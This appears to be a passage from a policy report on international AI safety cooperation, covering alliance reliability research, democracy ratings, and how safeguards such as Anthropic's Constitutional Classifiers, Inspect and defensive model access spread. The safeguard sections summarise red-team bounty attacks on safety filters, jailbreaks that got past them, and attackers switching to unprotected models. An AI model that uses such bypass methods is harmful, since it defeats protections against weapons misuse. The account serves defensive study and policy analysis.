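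Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. A rival Soviet system followed in 1971 but stayed small. Intelsat's members shared costs, profits and technical information, much as the founders of an allied AI project might.

But the United States had particular reasons to share control of Intelsat. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it could not run a worldwide network without ground stations in other countries. A company needs far less help from foreign governments to sell access to an AI model abroad. The United States does depend on foreign chipmakers, and Forethought thinks US allies have more to offer in AI than they did in satellites. But armed forces ran their own satellite systems outside Intelsat, whereas a single general-purpose AI model could have both military and commercial uses. Its owner would find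 it much harder to share the model for commercial use while keeping its military capabilities to itself.

Timing may be the biggest difference. The 1964 terms were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The United States accepted this loss because it had promised to renegotiate and still needed partners. Forethought's draft AI treaty copies the two stages but allows the second to begin as late as five years after the project has built AGI, when the government with 52% of the shares might not need anyone's consent.

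## Do shared values make cooperation more likely to hold?

Most of the proposed institutions would start with democracies. Amodei wants democracies to build AI "according to their common values", and all nine founders of the project that Forethought describes are democracies. Research on alliances and trade gives this choice some support, since democracies sign more agreements with one another and several studies find that they keep them more reliably. But this is partly because democracies make cautious promises and most of them are in peaceful regions. Democracies agree about the gravest dangers of AI, but so do many autocracies, and democracies disagree with one another about much else in AI.

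### Four ways values could help

A government may mind less if a partner with similar values wins a race. In the race models, this is low enmity, and it weakens the temptation to cut safety. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that friendship can make a partner's success tolerable without ensuring cooperation. Britain and the United States worked on the bomb together under a 1943 agreement, but in 1946 Congress barred American officials by law from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The American government did not treat it as a threat, and full cooperation resumed in 1958.

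Democratic leaders may also make more credible promises, because voters can punish a leader who breaks one and courts can enforce a promise that has become law. But an election can bring in a leader who never supported the promise.

Open societies should be easier to check, because journalists, opposition parties and whistleblowers can expose a government that cheats. Australians could follow the delays after the Medicare breach almost day by day because the emails came before parliament. But journalists cannot see what happens inside a company's data centre, and Australia learned of the breach only when OpenAI reported it.

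Finally, partners with similar values may agree on what counts as harm and so be able to use the same test, though even close partners differ on this. In the AI institutes' ten-language exercise, a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation turned out to ask for something legal in Canada.

Scholars have studied the credibility of promises most closely, because treaties and wars leave records that they can count.

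### How often allies turn up

The Atlantic Council's *Why democracies stick together* (2025) distinguishes democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies do not go to war with one another, from the democratic alliance hypothesis, which holds that they tend to become allies. An AI agreement depends on whether partners keep their promises when doing so becomes difficult, which neither idea addresses.

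Researchers measure the reliability of alliances by listing those that a war put to the test and checking what each member did. Studies from the 1980s concluded that states kept only about a quarter of their commitments. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains that these studies measured whether a state had joined its ally's war, although some treaties promise only neutrality or consultation. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two co-authors therefore checked the treaty texts and counted only wars that met the treaties' terms. For example, the United States had promised in a Southeast Asian pact to defend Pakistan against communist aggression, so it did not break that pact by staying out when India attacked in 1971. By this count, states kept 74.5% of their commitments between 1816 and 1945.

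Later estimates are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states kept 50% of their alliance commitments in war, with 66% before 1945 and only 22% afterwards. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses newer data covering two centuries and finds a rate of about two thirds. It also finds a lower rate after 1945, especially for alliances with several members, but attributes the low rate for those alliances to a few closely related cases. Estimates for much the same history range from half to three quarters, depending on how researchers code a few dozen wars. Variation that large could easily obscure a modest difference between democracies and autocracies.

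In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that autocracies broke their alliance commitments more often than democracies did. But major powers also broke theirs more often than smaller states, and many violations followed a change in a state's power or in how it made policy. The United States, the country that matters most in AI, is both a democracy and a major power, so these findings support opposite predictions about whether it would keep its commitments.

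Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argued that an alliance is popular while it deters attack, but that voters may refuse to fight once deterrence fails, and that elections keep changing whose preferences count. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid.

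Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, used bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 to test whether elections make countries less reliable allies. Autocracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader drew support from different groups than the previous leader had. Democracies did not show this pattern, which is good evidence that frequent elections need not make a country unreliable.

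Military alliances are weaker evidence for AI, because an alliance rests on a formal treaty and has officers and ministry officials whose careers depend on it, while most AI agreements are pledges. The United States withdrew its rule on chip exports four months after the previous administration issued it. It also decided to leave the Paris climate agreement in 2017 and again in 2025, each time within months of a change of president. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that new leaders may change course when they represent different interests from their predecessors. AI policy has few of the obstacles that would slow them down.

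### Safe neighbourhoods

Most democracies are in peaceful regions, which may explain their record as allies better than their constitutions do. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, point out that an ally in a quiet region rarely has to prove its loyalty. Peace may also help create democracy, since a state without hostile neighbours needs a smaller army and less concentrated power. Differences between democracies and autocracies may therefore reflect how safe their regions are.

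In an earlier draft, Gibler and Nieman (2019) tried to separate the effects of regime type and political environment by estimating them together, using records of alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001. The environment predicted which alliances would prove reliable, but regime type did not. Alliances meant to deter an attacker in a dangerous region were particularly unreliable. Nieman and Gibler note that shared democracy did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938. They add that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60% despite an American pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory.

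Separating two things that usually occur together requires strong statistical assumptions, so this does not prove that democracy is irrelevant. It does suggest caution about any AI agreement whose members have not yet had a strong reason to break it. A pact to pause at a dangerous threshold could look solid for years if no member came near the threshold. It would be tested when one member was about to pull ahead.

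Storm explains that the method also leaves out alliances that successfully deter attack, and credits a state with keeping its promise only if it goes to war. American warships helped Taiwan during the crisis of 1958, but the United States did not enter a war, so a strict coding counts this as a broken promise. Under such rules, the United States has kept none of its commitments since 1945, although most of its alliances have survived.

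Allies seem to look beyond the treaty. In a study of alliances and military spending, DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) concluded that signals outside the alliance play an important role. Nieman and Gibler likewise advise junior partners to ask for troops, training and weapons instead of relying on written commitments. The nearest equivalent in AI would be data centres or shutdown switches in a partner's own territory.

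### What trade agreements add

The evidence that democracies make more agreements is stronger than the evidence that they keep them better. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff's *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002) found that, since the Second World War, democratic countries had been about twice as likely as autocratic ones to form preferential trade agreements, and pairs of democracies about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies.

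*Why Democracies Cooperate More* argues that voters notice high prices but cannot tell whether their leader's protectionism or a bad world economy is to blame. A trade agreement helps them tell the difference, because foreign partners will complain loudly if the leader breaks it. A leader who has to win elections can therefore gain by signing one. In the paper's formal model, an agreement becomes more likely as either country becomes more democratic, so the explanation does not depend mainly on shared values. It also implies that a democracy should be a better partner for an autocracy than another autocracy would be.

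Later work fits this account. Mansfield and Milner (2017) studied agreements formed since 1962 and found that democracies were more likely to sign them in hard economic times, when leaders most need to reassure the public. Democratic leaders who did so stayed in office longer than those who did not. *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration*, by Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, ranked regional arrangements by depth, from simple trade preferences to full economic unions. Democracies were more likely than other states to join, and the gap grew with the depth of the arrangement. This is encouraging for proposals that governments share an AI laboratory as well as test results.

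There are also reasons for doubt. *Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai 2002) re-examines a model by Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff in which two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do. It shows that this result depends on what the decision-makers want. Two democracies run by protectionists may not agree on much. Electoral systems also matter. Between 1980 and 2003, democracies with majoritarian rules or single-member districts were more likely to violate world trade rules than those with proportional representation. The United States, Britain, Canada and India all elect their main legislative chambers from single-member districts.

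Voters would also find it harder to play this role in AI. Shoppers notice prices, but voters wouldn't notice that a government had let a company skip testing whether its model could help make biological weapons unless someone told them, such as an AI institute that was free to publish. Trade agreements also benefit exporters, who then want the agreements to last, whereas few companies would profit immediately from a safety agreement.

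### Signing what they already meant to do

States choose which agreements to join, and they mostly avoid those that would require something they don't intend to do, as Duck of Minerva's *International institutions mobilize* (2013) observes. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that willing states signed. This problem affects all of this research, and more data alone cannot solve it.

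Suppose that 20 governments consider a pact requiring pre-deployment testing. Twelve of them, including ten democracies, had already decided to require tests. Those twelve sign, along with one government that had not planned to require tests, and all 13 comply. The pact has changed the conduct of only one country, but someone who saw just the list of members might conclude that democracies keep their word and that the pact works.

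Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Most of those that accepted it complied, and early researchers took this as a sign that the promise had constrained them. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) found that countries tended to accept the obligation when they were already prepared to meet it. After she accounted for this, the promise itself had little effect.

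Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. According to *Careful Commitments*, alliances among democracies more often provide for consultation than for automatic military help, and their defence pacts more often limit when the duty to help applies. The paper argues that leaders who would face serious consequences for breaking a promise word it carefully. The Paris Declaration has many such limits, including the phrase "where appropriate" in its provision on outside testing, so signatories could comply fully and change very little.

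An agreement can still change behaviour if it gives people at home something to demand from their government. A campaign group can point to a minister's signature and ask for the law needed to carry out the agreement. But Duck of Minerva also discusses political scientist Stephen Chaudoin's reply that those who would lose from compliance organise too. In AI, the likely losers include some of the world's most valuable companies.

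### Which AI institutions ask for shared values

Few AI institutions set any values-based condition for joining. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) classified 15 prominent agreements and bodies by who may join. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, also scored what each one emphasises by adding up the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting the weight it gives to rights and safety. Scores can range from −2 (only rights and safety) to +3.

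| Who may join | Agreements and bodies | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| States with shared values | Global Partnership on AI, network of AI institutes, G7 Hiroshima process, Council of Europe convention | −1.5 to −1 |
| States with certain capabilities | OECD AI Principles | −1 |
| States in one region | EU AI Act, ASEAN guide, African Union strategy | −2 to +1.5 |
| A "club" | Bletchley and Seoul declarations, BRICS statement | −1 to +2 |
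| Any state | United Nations dialogue and panel, UNESCO recommendation, China's 2023 initiative, China's World AI Cooperation Organization | 0 to +2 |

The clearest example of a values-based body is the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. Its founders committed to AI consistent with human rights and their "shared democratic values". The Council of Europe's convention names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Chinese texts refer to sovereignty, equality and development, and require no particular political system.

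Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies with a values test for membership lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to all give more weight to sovereignty and development. Their coding supports this, but it combines rights and safety in one score, and the difference between the two matters for frontier models. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, scores −1, the same as the Global Partnership. This suggests that a text can focus on the dangers of AI without requiring its signatories to be democratic.

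Some of the labels are also debatable. Guey and colleagues classify the network of AI institutes as values-based, yet Singapore is a leading member. The table has a "club" category that the method description does not define, and nobody has checked whether a second team would assign the same scores.

### Where democracies disagree

The most familiar gap, between Europe's binding rules and America's mostly voluntary ones, has narrowed somewhat. In *Allies and partners*, a brief for an Atlantic Council commission on American leadership in AI, Scott and Pan (2026) describe governments in Europe and elsewhere turning from new regulation towards economic growth, which they see as growing alignment with Washington. If they are right, a shared wish for growth has brought the allies closer by making them less willing to adopt the rules that a safety coalition would need.

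The European Union and the United States have long disagreed about surveillance. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not adequately protect the data. Replacing the arrangement took three years. Europeans also disagree among themselves. British police scan crowds with live facial recognition, while the EU's AI Act forbids police to use it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

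Some democracies hold positions on military use that are closer to those of autocracies than to one another's. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four, India voted against it with Russia, Belarus and Mali. Austria has campaigned for a binding treaty, while the United States prefers nonbinding rules. Natorski notes that scholars have documented how hard it is to reach agreement in these talks. The Council of Europe avoided the problem by leaving national defence out of its convention.

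Speech may be the subject on which democracies disagree most bitterly. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, but the American constitution protects it. If an AI model wrote a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, the text would be illegal in Germany and repugnant but lawful in the United States. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including former European commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

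The last dispute is about dependence on American companies. In a brief published eleven days before the order against Anthropic's models, Scott and Pan report fears that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. Several governments want data to stay within their borders, and some are considering favouring local suppliers in public contracts. Scott and Pan recommend that allies write safety and security standards together and that Washington present itself as reliable rather than superior.

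Only some of these disagreements affect frontier safety. Governments can disagree about Holocaust denial and still agree that a model must not help someone make smallpox. Shared values are most needed for judging everyday content and police conduct, but a coalition could let each member keep its own rules in those areas. They are least needed for mass-casualty weapons, because even hostile governments have similar fears about them. Military AI is the exception, because a measure that one member considers a safeguard may seem like a handicap to another.

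### Who would pass a test

A coalition that admitted only democracies would have to decide which countries qualify, and the latest ratings make that awkward. In its 2026 report, the Swedish institute V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that the country is still an electoral democracy, but that a stronger presidency has severely weakened checks and balances.

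India fares worse. V-Dem has called it an electoral autocracy since 2017, and it now ranks 105th of 179 countries for liberal democracy, according to Madhyamam's *India remains electoral autocracy*. The Wire's *Democracy declines globally, India among largest electoral autocracies* also lists Indonesia among the autocracies. The table compares V-Dem's ratings with two others. The V-Dem ratings are from 2026 for the United States, India and Indonesia and from 2025 for the rest. The other two columns are from editions published in 2025.

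| Country | V-Dem | Freedom House | Economist Intelligence Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |
| South Korea | Electoral democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
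| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Not Free | Authoritarian |

If the coalition admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies, it would exclude the United States, which has three quarters of the counted computing power, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips. If it also admitted electoral democracies, it would include both but still exclude India and Singapore, and Singapore has some of the best testing experience available. Under the Economist Intelligence Unit's looser threshold, every country in the table except the United Arab Emirates would qualify.

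Democracy ratings also change. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem's 2026 edition reclassified Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia as autocracies, and Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria as democracies. V-Dem warns that countries close to a threshold are hard to classify. If access to chips depended on being classified as a democracy, a country could lose it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

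Amodei would judge countries by what they do with AI instead of by an index. Members would need protections for civil liberties like those he proposes for the United States. One would stop officials from buying data that people have shared with private companies and analysing it in bulk, which he says current American law allows. Another would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. A strict reading of his standard would keep the United States out until it changed its laws.

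### Values compared with interests

The decline of democracy could strengthen the bond between the countries that remain democratic. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) found that democracies ally eagerly with each other when they are scarce, and that the bond weakens as democracy becomes common. V-Dem now counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and 74% of the world's people live in the autocracies. But with fewer democracies, a coalition would have fewer members to supply chips, money and expertise.

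Shared interests have sustained agreements between enemies, at least where each side could check the other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each country's inspectors monitored the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States complied, but it had already renounced such weapons in 1969.

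A programme of that size would have been harder to hide in a country with a free press and an independent legislature. Openness therefore matters most where inspection is weak, as it is in AI, because outsiders cannot yet confirm what a company is training. This seems a better reason to begin with democracies than the belief that they keep their promises. But openness depends on particular institutions, and a country can hold fair elections while its officials keep AI policy secret, as the White House did with its framework for testing models.

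Openness also doesn't give governments a reason to accept an expensive rule. Friendly governments can just as easily unite against strict rules, as the American-led statement of June 2026 on pro-growth policies showed. Members need a reason to support the rule itself, such as fear of an attack or access to something they want.

A coalition could then ask for the protections that each agreement relies on. A permanent contact point and a record of honest reporting may be enough for sharing incident reports, and Bahrain could offer both. A country that wanted to hold a copy of a frontier model's weights should also have independent inspectors, courts that can hear complaints against the government, and laws that protect whistleblowers. The United States would also have to show that its AI institute is free to publish bad news about an American model.

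## How does a safeguard move from one developer or country to another?

A developer can learn how a competitor's filter works by reading a paper about it, but to build a working one it still needs training data, dangerous questions to test the filter with, and people who can judge the model's answers. Some of these can be published, some can be shared safely only with a few trusted recipients, and each developer has to supply the rest itself.

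The risk determines how widely a safeguard has to spread before it does much good. An attacker blocked by a filter in one model can look for a model without it, whereas accidents happen wherever people use AI.

### The parts of a safeguard

| Part | How it can move | Example: a filter against help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | In a public paper | Check the user's question and the model's answer together |
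| Software | Openly, unless it would show attackers how to get round it | Programs that run tests are public, while companies keep their own filters private |
| Dangerous test material | In confidence, to vetted recipients | Detailed questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers |
| Results | Summaries in public, details in confidence | The share of attacks that the filter stops, but not the prompts that got through |
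| Trained staff | By hiring, lending or teaching people | Biologists who can tell whether an answer would really help |

Canada's AI institute sorts information by who should receive it in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). The public should get enough to understand a test. Trusted bodies, such as other governments' institutes, can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of any weakness. An evaluator who cannot release test questions about nerve agents can still explain publicly how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few harmless examples.

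Companies are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also has three levels. Evaluators would publish their research question, general method and main findings, but share detailed threat scenarios only within trusted networks. They would report a specific weakness in a specific model only to those who need the information for a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency. Others might learn of it once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

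The two schemes differ most over jailbreaks. The Canadian institute would allow evaluators to send jailbreak methods to members of the AI institutes' network. Under the companies' scheme, Kenya's institute might hear that some model had a weakness, but not which model or how the attack worked. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) takes a middle position, in which the British and American institutes would share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

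### One filter, from publication to open-weight models

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of what the model may discuss, such as school chemistry, and what it may not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers for each rule, including translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The developer uses these examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One checks the user's question, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

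Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype filter by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. None got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the filter. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

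A competitor could rebuild this filter from the paper but not copy it exactly, since Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security. It would also have to test its own version, because even a perfect copy of the classifier could fail to block an answer if the software around it had an error. During the trial, one attack looked like a complete success until the team found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user afterward.

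A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways around the older design, which judged questions and answers separately. The new classifier judges them together. This takes 50% more compute, so the researchers first screen conversations with a "probe", which needs much less compute and uses signals the protected model already computes while writing its answer. Only about 5.5% of conversations then go on to the full classifier.

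In December 2025 Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anyone. It flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Most of the improvement from 3,800 per million apparently came from earlier adjustments, because the older design refused only 730 per million when Cunningham and colleagues ran it for comparison. The saving in computing is more impressive, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the older design. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

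A filter with a 24% overhead puts a developer at a disadvantage against a competitor without one, but an overhead below 1% hardly matters. In the race models, precautions that slow nobody down are among the most effective ways to reduce danger. Some of that gain could be lost to risk compensation if a developer trusted the filter enough to release a stronger model.

The probe is cheaper but harder to pass on. The older classifiers are separate programs that a developer could add to almost any model. A probe works only with the model whose internal signals it was trained on, so every new model needs its own. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot build a probe unless the supplier gives it access to those signals.

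There is little evidence that other developers have adopted Anthropic's method. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also has a two-stage filter, whose first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology. The two competitors' designs are similar, but that doesn't mean one learned from the other. Written policies have spread more visibly. The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but writing a framework costs much less than building a filter.

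The British and American institutes and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, have also tested various versions of the filter by attacking them. The published figures come from paid volunteers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck. They also found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most dangerous questions. But paid volunteers had failed to find one in an intermediate version too, and experts outside the programme then succeeded, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A government that wanted to rely on such a filter would need equally skilled experts to test it.

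None of this protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter. Leaving dangerous biology papers out of the training data gives protection that stays with the weights, but a user who has the papers can train the model on them later.

### Why Inspect spread

Testing software has moved between organisations more easily. UK AISI published Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set a model tasks, score the results and keep complete records, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. The evaluator METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, another evaluator, switched from its in-house software to Inspect after a three-month trial because it had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Other governments also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed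 to the code. These figures come from the institute, and they don't show how many tests people run with Inspect or how well they run them.

An organisation that adopts Inspect saves months of work, even if nobody else adopts it. By contrast, a company that installs a biological-weapons filter pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Inspect also contains nothing that would help an attacker, so Britain could give it to everyone, including countries it would not trust with dangerous test questions.

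Besides software, evaluators need a safe place to run code that an AI model has written, a way to track and pay for their use of companies' models, and enough computing power to run large open-weight models. UK AISI found that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely write down how, so in 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which explains its own set-up and links to the code where that is public. A new institute could copy much of the design but would still have to buy the machines and hire people to run them.

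A country that copied the British AI institute's testing methods would also need permission to test unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But countries that copied the institute's methods did not acquire its relationships with the companies.

### Paying for research together

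A safeguard must exist before governments or companies can adopt it, and researchers do not yet know how to make very capable AI systems reliably do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, funds research on this problem with money from several countries and competing companies.

The UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia also support the fund. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*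 records a C$1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, enough for roughly one average grant.

Grant holders can also receive computing power and advice from the institute's own alignment researchers. The advice may be as useful as the money, because working with experienced people is one of the few ways to learn skills that aren't written down in papers. A researcher who learns to test a safeguard this way can later test safeguards for another government or company.

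Rivals can cooperate on early research because it gives none of them an immediate product, and each can use the published results. But the funding is small and irregular. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists a maximum grant of £1 million, which would not pay for experiments on the scale of a frontier training run. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the project's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

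### Giving defenders a dangerous model first

A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in or help defenders repair the flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, for defensive work only, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. In June it added around 150 more, including operators of communications networks and other essential services, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Every organisation had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

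Access crossed borders, but not in any obvious order of need. On 10 June, Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that BT, the telecommunications company, was the first British firm to join the project publicly. CISA, the American government's cyberdefence agency, had received full access to Mythos Preview only at about the same time, two months after the first companies. It still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

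Two days after Hale's report, the US government issued its order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reports that Anthropic began to restore selected organisations' access to Mythos in late June, after the government gave permission.

The benefits can reach organisations that never had access to the model. The model also searched open-source software, which companies and governments use worldwide, so a repair there helps everyone who installs the update. Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected flaws in these projects, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious.

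Repairing the flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This is an early figure, from less than two months into the programme, and many maintainers are volunteers. But a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can make repairs. Governments could help by paying maintainers, which requires neither access to Mythos nor American permission.

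### A warning without the details

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The public learned of the discovery in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures from AI companies, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American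 partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

A warning this vague can be useful because a remedy already exists. The US standards agency, NIST, has published post-quantum standards that rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. A bank can therefore switch without knowing what is wrong with its present system. The maintainers of open-source software, however, cannot repair a flaw until someone shows them where it is.

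Those who received the warning responded differently. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines were not optional. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Few safeguards for AI models can spread this easily, because most are not built into software that updates automatically.

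Secrecy also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum standards, and many people could not tell the two discoveries apart. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. Bitcoin's price plunged. The coordinated statements of 5 December were meant to calm people, but they would have helped more if they had been issued on 2 December.

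Britain got its information through an old intelligence partnership, not through the network of AI institutes or any recent AI agreement. A country without such a partnership may have had only the public warning. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the United States waited before telling Britain.

### When nine out of ten is enough

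Suppose that ten equally capable models are on the market and that nine of them have a filter that always works. A hundred people want help with a biological weapon, ten of them using each model. If none of them ever changes model, the filter stops 90 and leaves 10. But some of the 90 will try elsewhere. If c is the share of models with the filter and q is the share of blocked attackers who find the unprotected model, the share of attackers who still get help is:

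(1 − c) + cq

With c at 0.9 and q at 0.6, this comes to 0.64. The filter is on nine tenths of the models but stops only about a third of the attackers, and it would stop none if every attacker switched.

Accidents work differently. Suppose each of the ten models has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the accidents are independent, and another safeguard prevents all of them.

| | No model protected | Nine of ten protected | All protected |
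|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get help, if none switch | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Attackers who get help, if 60% of those blocked switch | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Attackers who get help, if all of those blocked switch | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one accident in a year | 18.3% | 2% | 0% |

Protecting nine of the ten models removes almost nine tenths of the accident risk. Even if the safeguard prevented only 90% of accidents in each protected model, the risk would fall from 18.3% to about 3.8%. A group of willing developers can therefore greatly reduce the risk of accidents without waiting for the last one to join. Against determined attackers, persuading the tenth developer may matter more than persuading the first nine, which is one argument for sharing some safeguards with rivals.

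The example is too pessimistic if the unprotected model is weaker than the others. If it gave attackers only a quarter of the chance of success that the best models would, the filters on the other nine would still prevent three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even if every attacker switched. This benefit lasts only until the weaker model improves. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and that the gap is now smaller. The delay may be different for biology, but governments could use even a few months to prepare, for example by tightening checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

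Measures that protect the target have an advantage here, because a repaired program resists attacks from every model, whether or not the model has a filter. But attackers can also choose their targets. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May were in 281 projects, an average of nearly six each. A maintainer who fixes five of six serious flaws still leaves one that attackers can use.

The accident figures also assume that safeguards fail independently. If nine developers use the same safeguard and it has a hidden fault, all nine lose their protection at once. Shared testing software could make this worse, since an error in the software might hide the fault from every evaluator. Some variety in safeguards and tests is therefore worth keeping, even though it makes results harder to compare.

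## Can law and certification carry safeguards across borders?

Developers are more likely to adopt a safeguard when a large market requires it, and this may also benefit people in countries without such a law. The European Union's AI Act is the main test of this for frontier models. American companies have written safety documents for use in both Europe and California, but there is much less evidence that the Act has changed the models themselves. Governments could also certify one another's oversight or accept one another's tests, as they do for aircraft and security products.

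### Why a law can reach beyond its own market

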